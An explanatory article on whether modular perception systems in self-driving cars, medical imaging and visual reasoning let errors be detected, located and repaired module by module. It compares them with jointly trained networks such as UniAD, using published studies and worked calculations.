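# Modular perception systems: whether errors can be traced, audited and repaired module by module

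## What a modular perception system is, and what auditing one means

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into a description of the world. In a self-driving car, it takes in camera images and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and produces, many times a second, something like a list of nearby cars and pedestrians with their positions and speeds. Other software uses that list to decide how to steer and brake. When the list is wrong, how hard it is to find out why depends partly on how engineers built the system.

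Many engineers build perception systems from modules. A module is a part of the system with its own name, task, inputs and outputs, such as a pedestrian detector, a depth estimator, or a tracker that follows objects from one moment to the next. An interface is the output that one module passes to the next. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes modular design as the predominant approach in automated driving, with neural networks doing more and more of the work inside individual modules. The alternative is a single network that engineers train as a whole, from sensor data to final output.

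The modules rarely run in sequence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes robot software as a graph of small programs that run at their own rates and send each other messages of fixed types over named channels. On a drone, an object detector might run 30 times a second while the 3D map updates twice a second. The Robot Operating System, the standard software for this, includes tools for logging and replaying the messages, so recording the interfaces is routine.

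### A camera, a lidar and a missed pedestrian

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives a small example that is enough for most of what follows. One module detects obstacles in camera images, another detects them in lidar scans, and a fusion module merges the two lists of obstacles into one.

*CLIFE* (Bang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system with this shape, which watches for pedestrians and cyclists at 12 intersections in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Each entry in its camera list holds an identifier, a 2D box in pixels, a class such as "pedestrian", a confidence score and the time when tracking began. Lidar entries hold the same information, but with a 3D box in metres. Bang and colleagues also preserve spare fields for data such as velocity and heading, partly so that people can audit the system. The Autoware Foundation specifies a similar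 object list for its open-source driving software, with an explicit probability that each object exists.

CLIFE's fusion module projects every lidar object onto the camera image, using a matrix estimated by a separate calibration routine. For each camera object, it searches for lidar objects of the same broad category within a set pixel distance and pairs the camera object with the nearest one. A paired object gets its class from the detector with the higher confidence score, its position from the camera and its velocity from the lidar.

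Suppose a warning system relies on the fused list and fails to warn about a pedestrian. If someone logged the interfaces, an investigator can look for the pedestrian in each list from that moment.

| Camera list | Lidar list | Fused list | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | absent | both detectors; fusion had nothing to merge |
| present | absent | absent | the lidar detector, and fusion, which dropped the camera's entry |
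| present | present | absent | fusion, or the calibration it depends on |
| present | present | present | whatever uses the list |

The second row should not normally occur in CLIFE, because its fusion module passes unpaired objects along as "camera-only" or "lidar-only". Its typical fusion error is to list one object twice. If a camera has shifted on its mount, for example, the camera and lidar detections of a pedestrian are too far apart to be paired, and one person shows up as two. So a reader of the log needs to know how the fusion rule works as well as what the lists contain.

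A more basic limit is that a log records only what the modules put out, which may not match what was in the street. The first row of the table looks exactly like the log of an empty crossing. Telling the two apart requires ground truth, the known correct answer against which an output is scored. For CLIFE, Bang and colleagues annotated 9,000 pairs of camera and lidar frames. An off-the-shelf detector drafted the camera labels and people corrected them. People also corrected the lidar labels, but those started from the output of the lidar module itself, so a pedestrian that the module missed and the annotator overlooked would be missing from the ground truth too. The team also collected data at night and in heavy rain, when it would be most useful to know what the detectors miss, but left it out of the scoring because they could not annotate it reliably.

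### What a person can read at the interface

Researchers use the word "modular" for designs that have little in common. The most important difference for an auditor is how much of the data passed between modules a person can read.

Hand-built sensor pipelines like CLIFE are easy to audit because the interface is a list of objects with class names and measurements. How easy depends on where the sensor streams are combined. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) separates late fusion, where camera and lidar run as independent detectors, from early fusion, which merges the raw data, and mid-level fusion, which merges intermediate features. These features are unlabelled arrays of numbers computed inside a network. A diagram of a mid-level fusion system may still show a box marked "camera", but the system may not produce a separate list of camera detections in which to look for the pedestrian.

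Some systems choose and connect their modules separately for each question. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes networks that answer questions about pictures. Given "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module produces a heatmap of red things and another a heatmap of circles. A third shifts the circle heatmap upwards, a fourth keeps only its overlap with the red one, and the last checks whether anything is left. A person can look at every heatmap. But the "red" module was not trained on pictures with the red things marked. Andreas and colleagues used joint training, also called end-to-end training, which adjusts all parts of a system together to reduce the error of the final output. They expected each module to learn its task as a by-product. The complete system also uses a guess from a component that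 reads only the question, so the answer "brown" to a question about a bear's colour may depend little on any heatmap.

Visual programs are easier to read. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, a system in which a language model turns an instruction into a short program without seeing the image. Each line calls one of 20 named modules, such as a face detector or a function that counts boxes. The neural modules are already trained for their own tasks, and the lines pass boxes, image crops, numbers and text to one another. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) treats VisProg and the similar ViperGPT as descendants of neural module networks, whose step-by-step traces it rates as more transparent than a single model.

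Concept bottleneck models put the interface inside one network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model to grade knee arthritis by first predicting ten clinical features, such as bone spurs, and then predicting severity from those ten values alone. Another identified birds from 112 attributes like wing colour. If $g$ maps the image $x$ to the attributes and $f$ maps the attributes to the answer, the prediction is $f(g(x))$. A user who sees a wrong attribute can overwrite it and get a new answer. (In the standard version this changes only that attribute. As Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, points out, birds with a black crown usually have a black throat as well, yet correcting the crown leaves the model's estimate for the throat where it was.)

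Koh and colleagues trained these models in several ways. They could fit $f$ and $g$ separately, or fit $g$ first and then fit $f$ to its predictions, or train both jointly by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the final answer $y_i$, $L_C$ measures the error in each attribute $c_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attributes count. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, nothing ties the slot marked "bone spurs" to bone spurs any more, and the model becomes an ordinary single network. The wiring diagram is the same throughout, so a diagram with named parts tells an auditor rather little about what those parts learned.

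Mixture-of-experts models have separate parts, but those parts have no named tasks. Each layer contains a set of small networks, the "experts", and a learned router sends each piece of input to a few of them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether experts specialise in subjects such as medicine or algebra. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested this on two language models. For each expert, they took the 20 input features that best predicted its selection and counted how many groups of related meaning those features fell into. An expert with one subject would score 1, and features scattered at random would score about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, a good deal closer to random than to a single subject. Image models might differ. A log entry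 that reads "expert 17" does not name a task that anyone could check, though Lasy and colleagues can partly describe, after the fact, which inputs cause an expert to be selected.

In driving, single networks map raw sensor data straight to a trajectory, as *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) defines them. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) credits them with fewer components but lists lack of interpretability as a major weakness. They have no interface to read, so researchers have to interpret their internal activity. Koh and colleagues did this with an ordinary bird classifier by training probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity, to recover the bird attributes. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models, so they were less accurate but still recovered most of them.

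### Detecting, locating, explaining and repairing

Calling an error "traceable" can mean several things, which people often confuse. Detecting an error means knowing that the fused list is wrong. Locating it, or error localisation, means knowing which module or processing stage it came from, such as the lidar detector. Explaining it means knowing why that module failed. For example, the lidar detector may have missed a pedestrian because she was in a wheelchair, far away, and hit by only a handful of laser points. Repairing the error means changing something so that the system gets such cases right from then on.

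Succeeding at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the next. Antonante and colleagues describe a check that compares the camera list with the lidar list. If the lists disagree, one of the detectors is wrong (or the check raised a false alarm), but the disagreement alone doesn't show which one. If both detectors miss the pedestrian, the lists agree and the check can pass. Their paper covers detecting and locating faults, and leaves what a car should do about them to future work.

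VisProg is one of the few systems where researchers traced errors to their sources by hand and then tried to reduce them. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 samples per task and sorted the errors by source. On compositional questions about images, the biggest source was a badly written program, which affected 16% of samples. On a task with pairs of images, they estimated from the error counts that a better question-answering module could improve performance by up to 24%, but they did not test a replacement. Instead, they changed the users' instructions and left every module as it was. Changes such as writing "kitchen appliance" instead of "item" raised the score for tagging objects correctly from 63.7 to 75.7 out of 100. They measured this gain on the same instructions whose failures they had just studied.

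Some errors come from faults such as a loose cable or a crashed program, and engineers have long had monitors for these. Antonante and colleagues are mostly concerned with neural networks that give the wrong output because the image is unlike anything in their training data, even though the code has no bug and the hardware has no fault. In these cases there may be no error message and no faulty line of code to fix. Most of the errors that matter for the argument over modules are of this kind.

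A module-level audit checks one module's behaviour inside the running system, and the auditor may not have built that module. Even the people who built the system may not have built every module in it. CLIFE's lidar module, for example, is a commercial product with a fixed list of classes and a model that users cannot customise. Bang and colleagues can compare its output with ground truth and show that it misses wheelchair users, but they can't retrain it.

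### The claim

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) makes one of the strongest claims for modules, that splitting perception into specialised units "makes errors traceable and correctable at their source". Luthra argues for this largely by analogy with the brain's division of labour. The paper's experiment measures how consistently features activate inside a language model across 200 text prompts, split by subject. It involves no sensor and doesn't test whether errors can be traced or corrected. Luthra also says the field still needs tools for module-level auditing. The claim is therefore a hypothesis about systems that people could build, and whether it holds depends on the answers to five questions.

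- Can anyone find the faulty module? Ground truth makes this much easier. Without it, investigators depend on checks between modules, and on the number of simultaneous faults that those checks are sure to identify correctly, which engineers call diagnosability.
- Do modules do what their names promise, and does the rest of the system use their outputs that way? This is the problem of faithfulness, and the "red" module that nobody taught about red is an example.
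- Does repairing one module repair the system? A fusion module that engineers tuned around a poor lidar detector may do worse with a good one.
- Can people diagnose a single network just as well? If probes and similar tools are good enough, named modules lose much of their advantage.
- Do investigators, regulators and users gain anything? An object list is no help after a crash if nobody saved it, or if the manufacturer won't hand it over.

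## The case for building perception from named modules

The main practical argument for modules is that engineers can work on one part at a time. A team can score a pedestrian detector against labelled images before anyone has built the rest of the car. If the detector does badly at night, they can collect night images and retrain it. If a supplier offers a better one, they can swap it in, provided it lists the pedestrians it detects in the same format. When something goes wrong, people can read that list, just as they can read the output of each line in a visual program. A second detector with a different sensor can also catch some of the pedestrians that the first one misses.

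Engineers can also test and retrain a single network, but by default only as a whole. People who favour modules think this difference matters most when a system fails. The quality of their evidence varies a lot. Luthra makes the boldest claim with very little evidence, while a team working with an eye hospital demonstrated a smaller one.

### Luthra's blueprint and its one experiment

Luthra's design has not been built. Its specialist encoders are networks that each turn one kind of input, such as speech or images, into arrays of numbers. A shared workspace maps those arrays into a common space, so that a program can match a sound to a picture. A router selects which specialists to run on a given input. Later modules then send feedback to earlier ones. For example, a language module that predicts French would bias the speech module towards recognising French, and the cycle would repeat until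 the modules' outputs stopped changing.

Luthra argues that engineers could train each specialist, and inspect and debug its output, separately from the others, and that a failure in one would not destabilise the rest. Engineers could also inspect the router's choices. Hallucinations (confident outputs with no basis in the input) would become provisional guesses that other modules could check and reject.

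Parts of the design make this harder. The workspace holds arrays of numbers, which people can't read as they would an object list. The feedback also lets errors travel in both directions. If the language module wrongly predicts French, the speech module may produce a bad French transcript, and someone inspecting it will probably blame the speech module. In a one-way system like the camera and lidar pipeline in Chattanooga, an investigator can at least rule out everything downstream of the first bad output.

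The experiment tests a much narrower idea. Luthra used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a model's internal activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Luthra applied them to one middle layer of Mistral-7B, a text-only language model, as it processed 200 short prompts, 50 from each of four domains: vision, language, cross-modal and reasoning. In the "monolithic" condition, Luthra trained one autoencoder with 1,024 features on all the prompts. In the "modular" condition, Luthra trained four autoencoders with 256 features each, one per domain, and used each prompt's known label to send it to the right one. The only modules were these autoencoders. Mistral-7B itself had none and stayed the same throughout.

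The main measure was how consistently the same features became active within a domain. For two prompts with sets of active features $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average overlap rose from 55.7% with the single autoencoder to 71.1% with the four small ones. The gain was largest for reasoning prompts (25.4 percentage points) and smallest for language prompts (3.8). But the features hardly specialised. Only 6.2% of the top features were exclusive to one domain, compared with 5.0% (±1.0) when Luthra assigned prompts to the autoencoders at random.

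The rise in overlap could also be due to the autoencoder's size. An autoencoder with 256 features has fewer to choose from than one with 1,024, so two prompts may share more of them whatever their subject. Measuring the overlap for a single 256-feature autoencoder trained on all 200 prompts could rule this out. Luthra trained this control but, according to the results in the appendix, did not measure its within-domain overlap. The main text nevertheless claims that the gain occurs "even at matched capacity", and a later passage of the appendix repeats the claim. Luthra did find that the control's features were more concentrated than the large autoencoder's, so size clearly affects these numbers.

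Luthra also trained each small autoencoder on just 50 prompts and scored it on the same 50. Luthra acknowledges this, and also that nobody checked whether the features mean anything to a person. Even a clean result would have shown only that splitting the data makes features more consistent, not that anyone can locate or repair a perception error.

### An eye-scan system with a readable middle

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) provide much better evidence in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. The team, from DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London, built a system that reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are 3D images of the retina made with near-infrared light. It recommends one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

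The system has two modules. A segmentation network turns the scan into a tissue map by giving every point one of 15 labels, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease such as fluid under the retina, and image artefacts. A classification network then receives the map, without the original scan, and produces the referral and a probability for each of several diseases.

De Fauw and colleagues trained the two modules separately. For the segmentation network, people outlined the tissues by hand in 877 scans, though only on about three of the 128 slices in each. The classifier learned from the tissue maps of 14,884 scans, each paired with the patient's diagnosis and best referral. So the segmentation network, unlike the "red" module, learned from examples of the task it is named for.

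Clinicians can inspect the map in a viewer, which also shows the referral, the disease probabilities, the volume and thickness of each tissue, and slices of the scan with the labels drawn in. Some parts of a scan are ambiguous even to experts, so the team trained five copies of the segmentation network, and the clinician can switch between their five maps. Where the maps differ, the scan is hard to read. If a referral looks wrong, the clinician can compare the map with the scan. Fluid marked on the map but absent from the scan suggests an error in the segmentation network, while a correct map suggests an error in the classifier. De Fauw and colleagues tested the system against clinicians but did not compare clinicians with and without the maps, so it is unknown how many wrong referrals the viewer would help them catch.

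The system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients. The two best of eight human experts, working from the same scans, got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong. A single network that De Fauw and colleagues trained to go straight from scan to referral also got 5.5% wrong, so the readable map did not reduce accuracy in this test.

The more important test was a scanner from a different manufacturer, on which the error rate for 116 new patients jumped to 46.6%. Tissue looks different on the new machine, and the maps showed that the segmentation network had labelled it as extra retinal layers. The five copies also produced very different maps, which was a warning sign. People outlined tissues in 152 scans from the new machine, and the team retrained the segmentation network on the old and new scans together, without changing the classifier. The error rate fell to 3.4%, about as good as on the original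 scanner given the small number of patients. With very little new data from a third scanner, the improvement was smaller.

| Scanner | New scans with outlined tissues | Wrong referrals before retraining | Wrong referrals after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon (original) | none | 55 of 997 (5.5%) | not applicable |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 152 | 54 of 116 (46.6%) | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 6 | 10 of 61 (16.4%) | 6 of 61 (9.8%) |

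In this case, people detected an error, located it in one module, explained it and repaired it by changing only that module. The repair also needed labels that are easier to produce, because a trained person can outline tissues from the scan alone, while determining the right referral for a patient requires going through later medical records.

This was a favourable case, however. The researchers had changed the scanner themselves, so they knew the cause before they saw the first bad map. They had also built one module to handle differences between scanners and another to handle differences between patients, so the problem fell within a single module. A problem that falls across both would be harder. The comparison with a single network covers only the original scanner, so nobody knows how many new scans that network would have needed to recover.

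The map also limits what the classifier can learn. De Fauw and colleagues point out that it allows only one label per pixel, and that some diagnoses may depend on information the labels leave out. *Automated FAZ segmentation and diabetic retinopathy classification using OCTA images* (2025) gives a possible example. It describes one network that outlines the small area without blood vessels at the centre of the retina, and a second that looks for diabetic eye disease using only that area. The outlines scored 97.5% for overlap with the correct ones. The second network separated healthy from diseased eyes perfectly, but when it also had to tell early from advanced disease, it scored 82%, or 87% in the best set-up, on a scale where 50% is chance. Since the outlines were so accurate, most of the remaining error probably comes from the second network, or from the small area not showing enough about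 how advanced the disease is, and better outlines would not fix either problem.

Other work on retinal scans since 2018 has used more than one design. De Fauw and co-inventors received a US patent in December 2020 on the general idea of segmenting an eye image and then classifying the result. The systems reviewed in *Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Classification of Retinal Optical Coherence Tomography Images* (2023) include one by Diao and colleagues that reverses the order, first sorting scans into healthy and diseased and then outlining the diseased regions. Both designs give the clinician an outline to look at, but in the reversed design the diagnosis comes first, so a correct outline is weaker evidence that the diagnosis had a good basis.

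### Mobileye's argument from data

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye make the most developed argument for modules in driving. Mobileye sells carmakers driver-assistance systems of the kind they defend, so they have a commercial interest, but they explain their reasoning in enough detail for others to check it.

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) showed that end-to-end training sometimes needs exponentially more examples than training a set of meaningful components. In their example, one image in 10,000 contains a tractor, and in one in a hundred of those the tractor is directly ahead. A vehicle detector can learn from all the tractor images, but a network trained only on the driver's actions can learn only from the few in which the tractor made the driver brake or steer, so it gets a hundredth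 of the useful data.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, explain the case for modules in terms of bias and variance. Bias is error that arises because the system's design can't represent everything that matters, and variance is error that arises because the system fits its training data too closely and does badly on new cases. Their preferred system first builds a "sensing state", a description of nearby road users, obstacles and drivable paths, and decides how to drive from that. They concede that this adds bias, because the description may leave out something important, but they say it reduces variance and means each subsystem needs far less data. They also suggest adding a subsystem that bypasses the sensing state, to recover some of what it leaves out. They cite Waymo's driverless cars as evidence that the remaining bias can be small enough for safe driving.

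Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz support this with a calculation about rare failures. In their example, a system has 1,000 rare failure cases, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour of driving, so it fails once per million hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would have one failure a day. To make the system ten times safer, engineers would have to fix 900 of the cases, which they estimate would take about three years. On their assumptions it would take more than six, because failures become less frequent as cases are fixed. But the same calculation applies to a modular system if its engineers wait for failures on the road before fixing them.

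In the 2024 essay, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that end-to-end driving moves the hand-written code between modules into the preparation of training data. They are responding to supporters who say the approach removes that code and its bugs. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so engineers have to remove those recordings before a network learns to imitate them. If the code that filters them out has a bug, the car may roll through stop signs although nothing in its own software looks wrong. They think bugs in a system's code may be easier to find, because programmers already have methods for finding them. That seems right for hand-written code, but modular systems also contain neural networks, and engineers have to prepare training data for those too.

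### Redundancy

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) gives modularity, redundancy and abstraction as three reasons for the company's approach. The company uses "abstraction" to mean structure that engineers supply, such as written safety rules, so that a network needn't learn it. Modularity lets engineers develop perception, planning and control independently, and add new parts. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the company is now developing a slower layer that reasons about context, on top of the fast one that plans the car's path.

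Redundancy means having more than one way to get the same answer. I-Connect007, a trade site, describes Mobileye's version as two independent perception subsystems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, each able to build a full model of the surroundings. Luthra makes a similar argument, that other modules can compensate when a sensor fails. How much this helps depends on how often both subsystems fail together:

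$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{cameras miss}) \times P(\text{radar–lidar misses} \mid \text{cameras miss})$$

Suppose the camera subsystem and the radar-and-lidar subsystem each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in 100 million. But if radar and lidar also miss 1% of the obstacles that the cameras miss, both miss one in a million, a hundred times as many. A column reposted on smartlab.news objects that the two subsystems' errors are not entirely independent, and that there is only one planner, so a second perception subsystem does not fix the planner's mistakes.

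Redundancy also has drawbacks. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that Shashua's presentation at the CES trade show in 2025 covered ways of combining subsystems and their problems, including a threefold rise in the probability of unnecessary braking. Letting any one of three subsystems trigger the brakes would cause roughly that increase. Other ways of combining them do not work for decisions with more than two options, such as where to steer.

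Redundancy can help engineers trace faults by giving them two outputs to compare, but it can also hide faults. If the radar and lidar keep compensating for a camera fault, the car drives correctly and nobody has a reason to investigate. Unless someone routinely compares the two outputs, the fault can remain until the radar and lidar also miss something.

### Mobileye's latest statement

In *Driving The Long Tail* (May 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that more data and bigger models help, but argue that progress this way is far too slow. In published scaling laws, a model's error falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is usually below 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, cutting the error from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ would take $(10^4)^{10} = 10^{40}$ times as much data. The exact figure means little, because it extrapolates far beyond the measured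 range and the best-known scaling laws come from language models.

A companion article, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), explains why learning might be this slow. In ordinary traffic, several actions are usually fine, but the training data shows only the one that the driver chose. Each such example therefore nudges the network in a partly random direction. After $T$ training steps, these nudges add up to noise of about $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. A rare situation with probability $p$ pushes the network consistently in the right direction, but only about $pT$ times. The ratio of signal to noise is then

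$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}$$

and the network can learn the rare situation only once this ratio is large enough, which takes about $1/(d\,p^2)$ steps. A situation that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive this for a very simple network with artificial data, and they say explicitly that end-to-end learning can still work.

Modules help because perception tasks usually have one right answer. A driver can pass a parked van in several acceptable ways, but either there is a pedestrian behind it or there isn't. If engineers train a detector to decide whether the pedestrian is there, most of the noise disappears. They also learn more from each mistake. When a network learns only from driving actions, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write, "credit assignment across components is poor", because a wrong turn of the wheel doesn't reveal which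 part of the processing caused it. This is the problem of error localisation again, but it arises during training rather than in an investigation.

However, this is an argument for labelled perception tasks, and engineers can use those without separate modules. In their 2024 essay, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe a single network with two outputs, one for driving and one for the sensing state, and suspect that Tesla uses something like it. Such a network gets much of the same benefit from labelled data, but nothing guarantees that its driving output depends on the sensing state that people can read.

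Mobileye's newest tool for finding failures doesn't depend on modules either. Meteor is an AI agent that examines a model's mistakes and proposes, in words, what they have in common. In one example, it suggests that the model gives too little weight to a visible person when the head or legs are hidden. It then searches Mobileye's recordings for scenes such as "torso visible, no legs" and checks whether the model does significantly worse on them than on average. If so, those scenes go into training, along with generated videos where real ones are scarce. The aim is to find model settings $\theta$ that minimise the error on the worst kind of scene:

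$$\min_\theta \max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a kind of scene that Meteor can describe, $G(s)$ produces many examples of it, and $\ell$ measures the model's error on each. Because the formula treats the model $f_\theta$ as one piece, Meteor could be used the same way on a single network. It locates a failure in a kind of scene, from which engineers can work out what data to add. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show examples of the failures Meteor finds but give no figures for how many it has fixed.

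## The case for one jointly trained network

People who favour a single network think interfaces between modules cause many of the errors that modules are supposed to help trace. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the usual complaints about modular driving systems: errors compound from one module to the next, interfaces lose information, and engineers tune each module for a goal that doesn't quite match good driving.

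### Compounding errors

Suppose a detector, a tracker and a module that forecasts where people will walk are each right 95% of the time, and that they fail independently. The chance that all three are right is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.857$$

so about one output in seven has an error somewhere behind it.

Real modules don't fail independently. Fog, for example, can blind the detector and a second module at the same moment. If all three modules fail on exactly the same inputs, they are all right 95% of the time. If no two ever fail on the same input, the three failure rates add up to 15%, and they are all right 85% of the time. Independent failures give about 86%, which is close to the worst case. These figures assume that each module is right 95% of the time inside the running system, which is often doubtful. If engineers measured the tracker's 95% on hand-corrected boxes,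 it will probably do worse on the boxes that the detector supplies.

Errors can also grow even when every module meets its own standard. Suppose the detector places a pedestrian 30 cm too far to the left in one frame and gets her position right a tenth of a second later. That is a small error for a detector, but a tracker that calculates her speed from those two positions will be wrong by 3 metres per second, and the forecast may show her running into the road. Trackers limit this problem by averaging over many frames. When it does occur, an investigator who checks the detector's list will find the pedestrian within 30 cm of her true position.

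A chain of modules can also recover from errors. For example, a tracker can keep tracking a pedestrian through a frame in which the detector missed her. So 86% is the chance that no module makes an error, and the final output may be correct more often than that.

Joint training helps limit compounding errors because the later stages learn from the earlier stages' real mistakes. Teams building modular systems can get some of this benefit by training each module on the actual output of the one before it, but they risk tuning it around the earlier module's faults.

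### What an object list leaves out

Let $S$ be the scene in the street, $X$ the sensor data, and $Z$ the object list that the perception modules compute from $X$. In a strictly modular car, the planner (the part that decides where to drive) receives only $Z$. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, is

$$I(S;Z) \le I(S;X)$$

where the mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. In words, processing the sensor data can lose information about the street but can't add any. Whatever the planner does with the list, it can't recover what the detector left out.

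Suppose a pedestrian is standing half-hidden behind a van. The detector estimates a 30% chance that someone is there, but its designers set it to list only objects above 50%. The planner receives "no object", as it would for an empty pavement, so it has to treat the two cases alike. If it had received the 30% estimate, it could have slowed down.

The inequality doesn't settle the argument, because it also applies to the layers of a single network. Most of the information in a camera image is irrelevant to driving, so losing it does no harm. Engineers can also widen the interface between modules. Autoware's object list includes existence probabilities, so it could pass on the pedestrian with a probability of 30%. It is harder for engineers to anticipate every field that might matter, such as which way she is looking. The trade site Teslarati reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's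 AI work, gave the similar example of whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put.

Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, measured how much a narrow interface can worsen a driving network's planning. They gave the planner different inputs and compared its planned paths with recordings of human drivers. When its only information about the surroundings was a set of boxes from the motion-prediction module, the planned path hit something 0.97% of the time and was on average 1.10 metres from the human's path. When the planner received the same module's internal arrays of numbers instead, the figures were 0.14% and 0.54 metres. The test was open-loop, meaning the planner never controlled a car or had to deal with the results of its decisions.

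### Modules tuned to their own scores

Standard detection scores don't reflect how much each object matters to the driver. A detector can improve its score by getting better at detecting parked cars far behind the vehicle, while still missing children who step out in front of it. Joint training instead adjusts the perception stages to reduce error in the planned path.

A change that improves a perception score can make driving worse. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) note in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that earlier work detected objects more accurately with a finer grid of features. In their own tests, however, a planner given the whole fine grid drove much worse than one given a compressed version.

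### UniAD, a single network with named stages

A jointly trained network can keep named stages. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented UniAD, which puts all the usual driving tasks into one trained network. Newer systems drive far better, but a survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls UniAD a conceptual turning point.

1. An encoder turns images from cameras around the car into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. Each cell of the grid holds unlabelled numbers.
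2. The tracking stage keeps a set of "queries", which are arrays of numbers that each stand for one road user. Every query collects information from the grid, and it lasts for as long as the road user stays in view. One extra query stands for the self-driving car itself.
3. The mapping stage does the same for lanes, dividers and crossings.
4. The motion stage combines the road-user and map queries and predicts several possible paths for each road user.
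5. The occupancy stage predicts which parts of the scene each road user will occupy over the next few moments.
6. The planner takes the car's own query, adds a command (left, right or straight on), collects more information from the grid and produces a path.

A last calculation, which runs only after training, moves the path away from places that the occupancy stage expects to be occupied. It looks for the path $\tau$ that minimises

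$$\lambda_{\text{coord}} \lVert \tau - \hat{\tau} \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat{O}^t)$$

where $\hat{\tau}$ is the planner's original path, $\hat{O}^t$ is the predicted occupancy at time $t$, and $D$ is large when the path comes close to an occupied spot.

The stages communicate mostly through queries, which people can't read. But the network also decodes the queries into boxes, lanes and predicted paths, which Hu and colleagues scored against labelled data during training. They first trained tracking and mapping together for six passes through the data, then all the stages for another 20. Jointly trained concept bottleneck models use the same idea, training intermediate outputs against labels alongside the final task.

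In open-loop tests, the path planned by the full UniAD system collided 0.43% of the time, compared with 0.77% for a version with no intermediate tasks. The worst result, 0.94%, came from a version that ran the tasks as separate branches and didn't pass their results to the planner. UniAD's intermediate stages were not the best available for their individual tasks. It scored 0.359 for tracking, against 0.378 for a specialised tracker, and was worse than an earlier system at marking the drivable area. Hu and colleagues accept this because they wanted perception that helps planning.

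These collision figures are less reliable than they look. Weng and colleagues found that UniAD's scoring method counted even the human drivers' recorded paths as collisions 0.38% of the time, because it used a coarse grid and ignored which way the car was pointing. They also tested a small network that received only the car's own motion and a navigation command, with no images. Its paths were on average 0.56 metres from the human drivers' paths, compared with 0.83 metres for UniAD's, because most of the recordings show cars going straight ahead. On turns and lane changes, however, it collided about six times as often as UniAD.

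### Causes or by-products

Suppose a car running UniAD hits a pedestrian, and the log shows that the tracking stage never listed her. That omission may not explain the crash, because the planner also takes information directly from the grid and may have had other evidence of her. Hu and colleagues describe cases in which the planned path was reasonable even though the tracker had missed objects. The planner's direct access to the grid makes the car safer, but it also makes the log less useful, because the list of tracked objects is no longer a complete record of what the plan was based on. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives more direct evidence that such planners can hold information about objects they fail to list. A monitor trained on the internal arrays of planners like UniAD could predict some of their collisions with objects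 that were missing from their own detections.

The planner also sometimes fails to avoid an object that is on the list. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) tested UniAD and a similar network, VAD, in a simulator built from recordings of real streets, with other vehicles placed on a collision course. When a vehicle approached head-on, the two networks crashed in 98–99% of scenarios. A simple hand-written rule that used the same networks' detections avoided nearly every crash with a stationary vehicle. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports that in a later run of the test, the rule scored 4.72 out of 5 on stationary obstacles with UniAD's detections and 4.82 with VAD's. So perception was good enough to avoid those crashes, but the trained planners made poor use of it.

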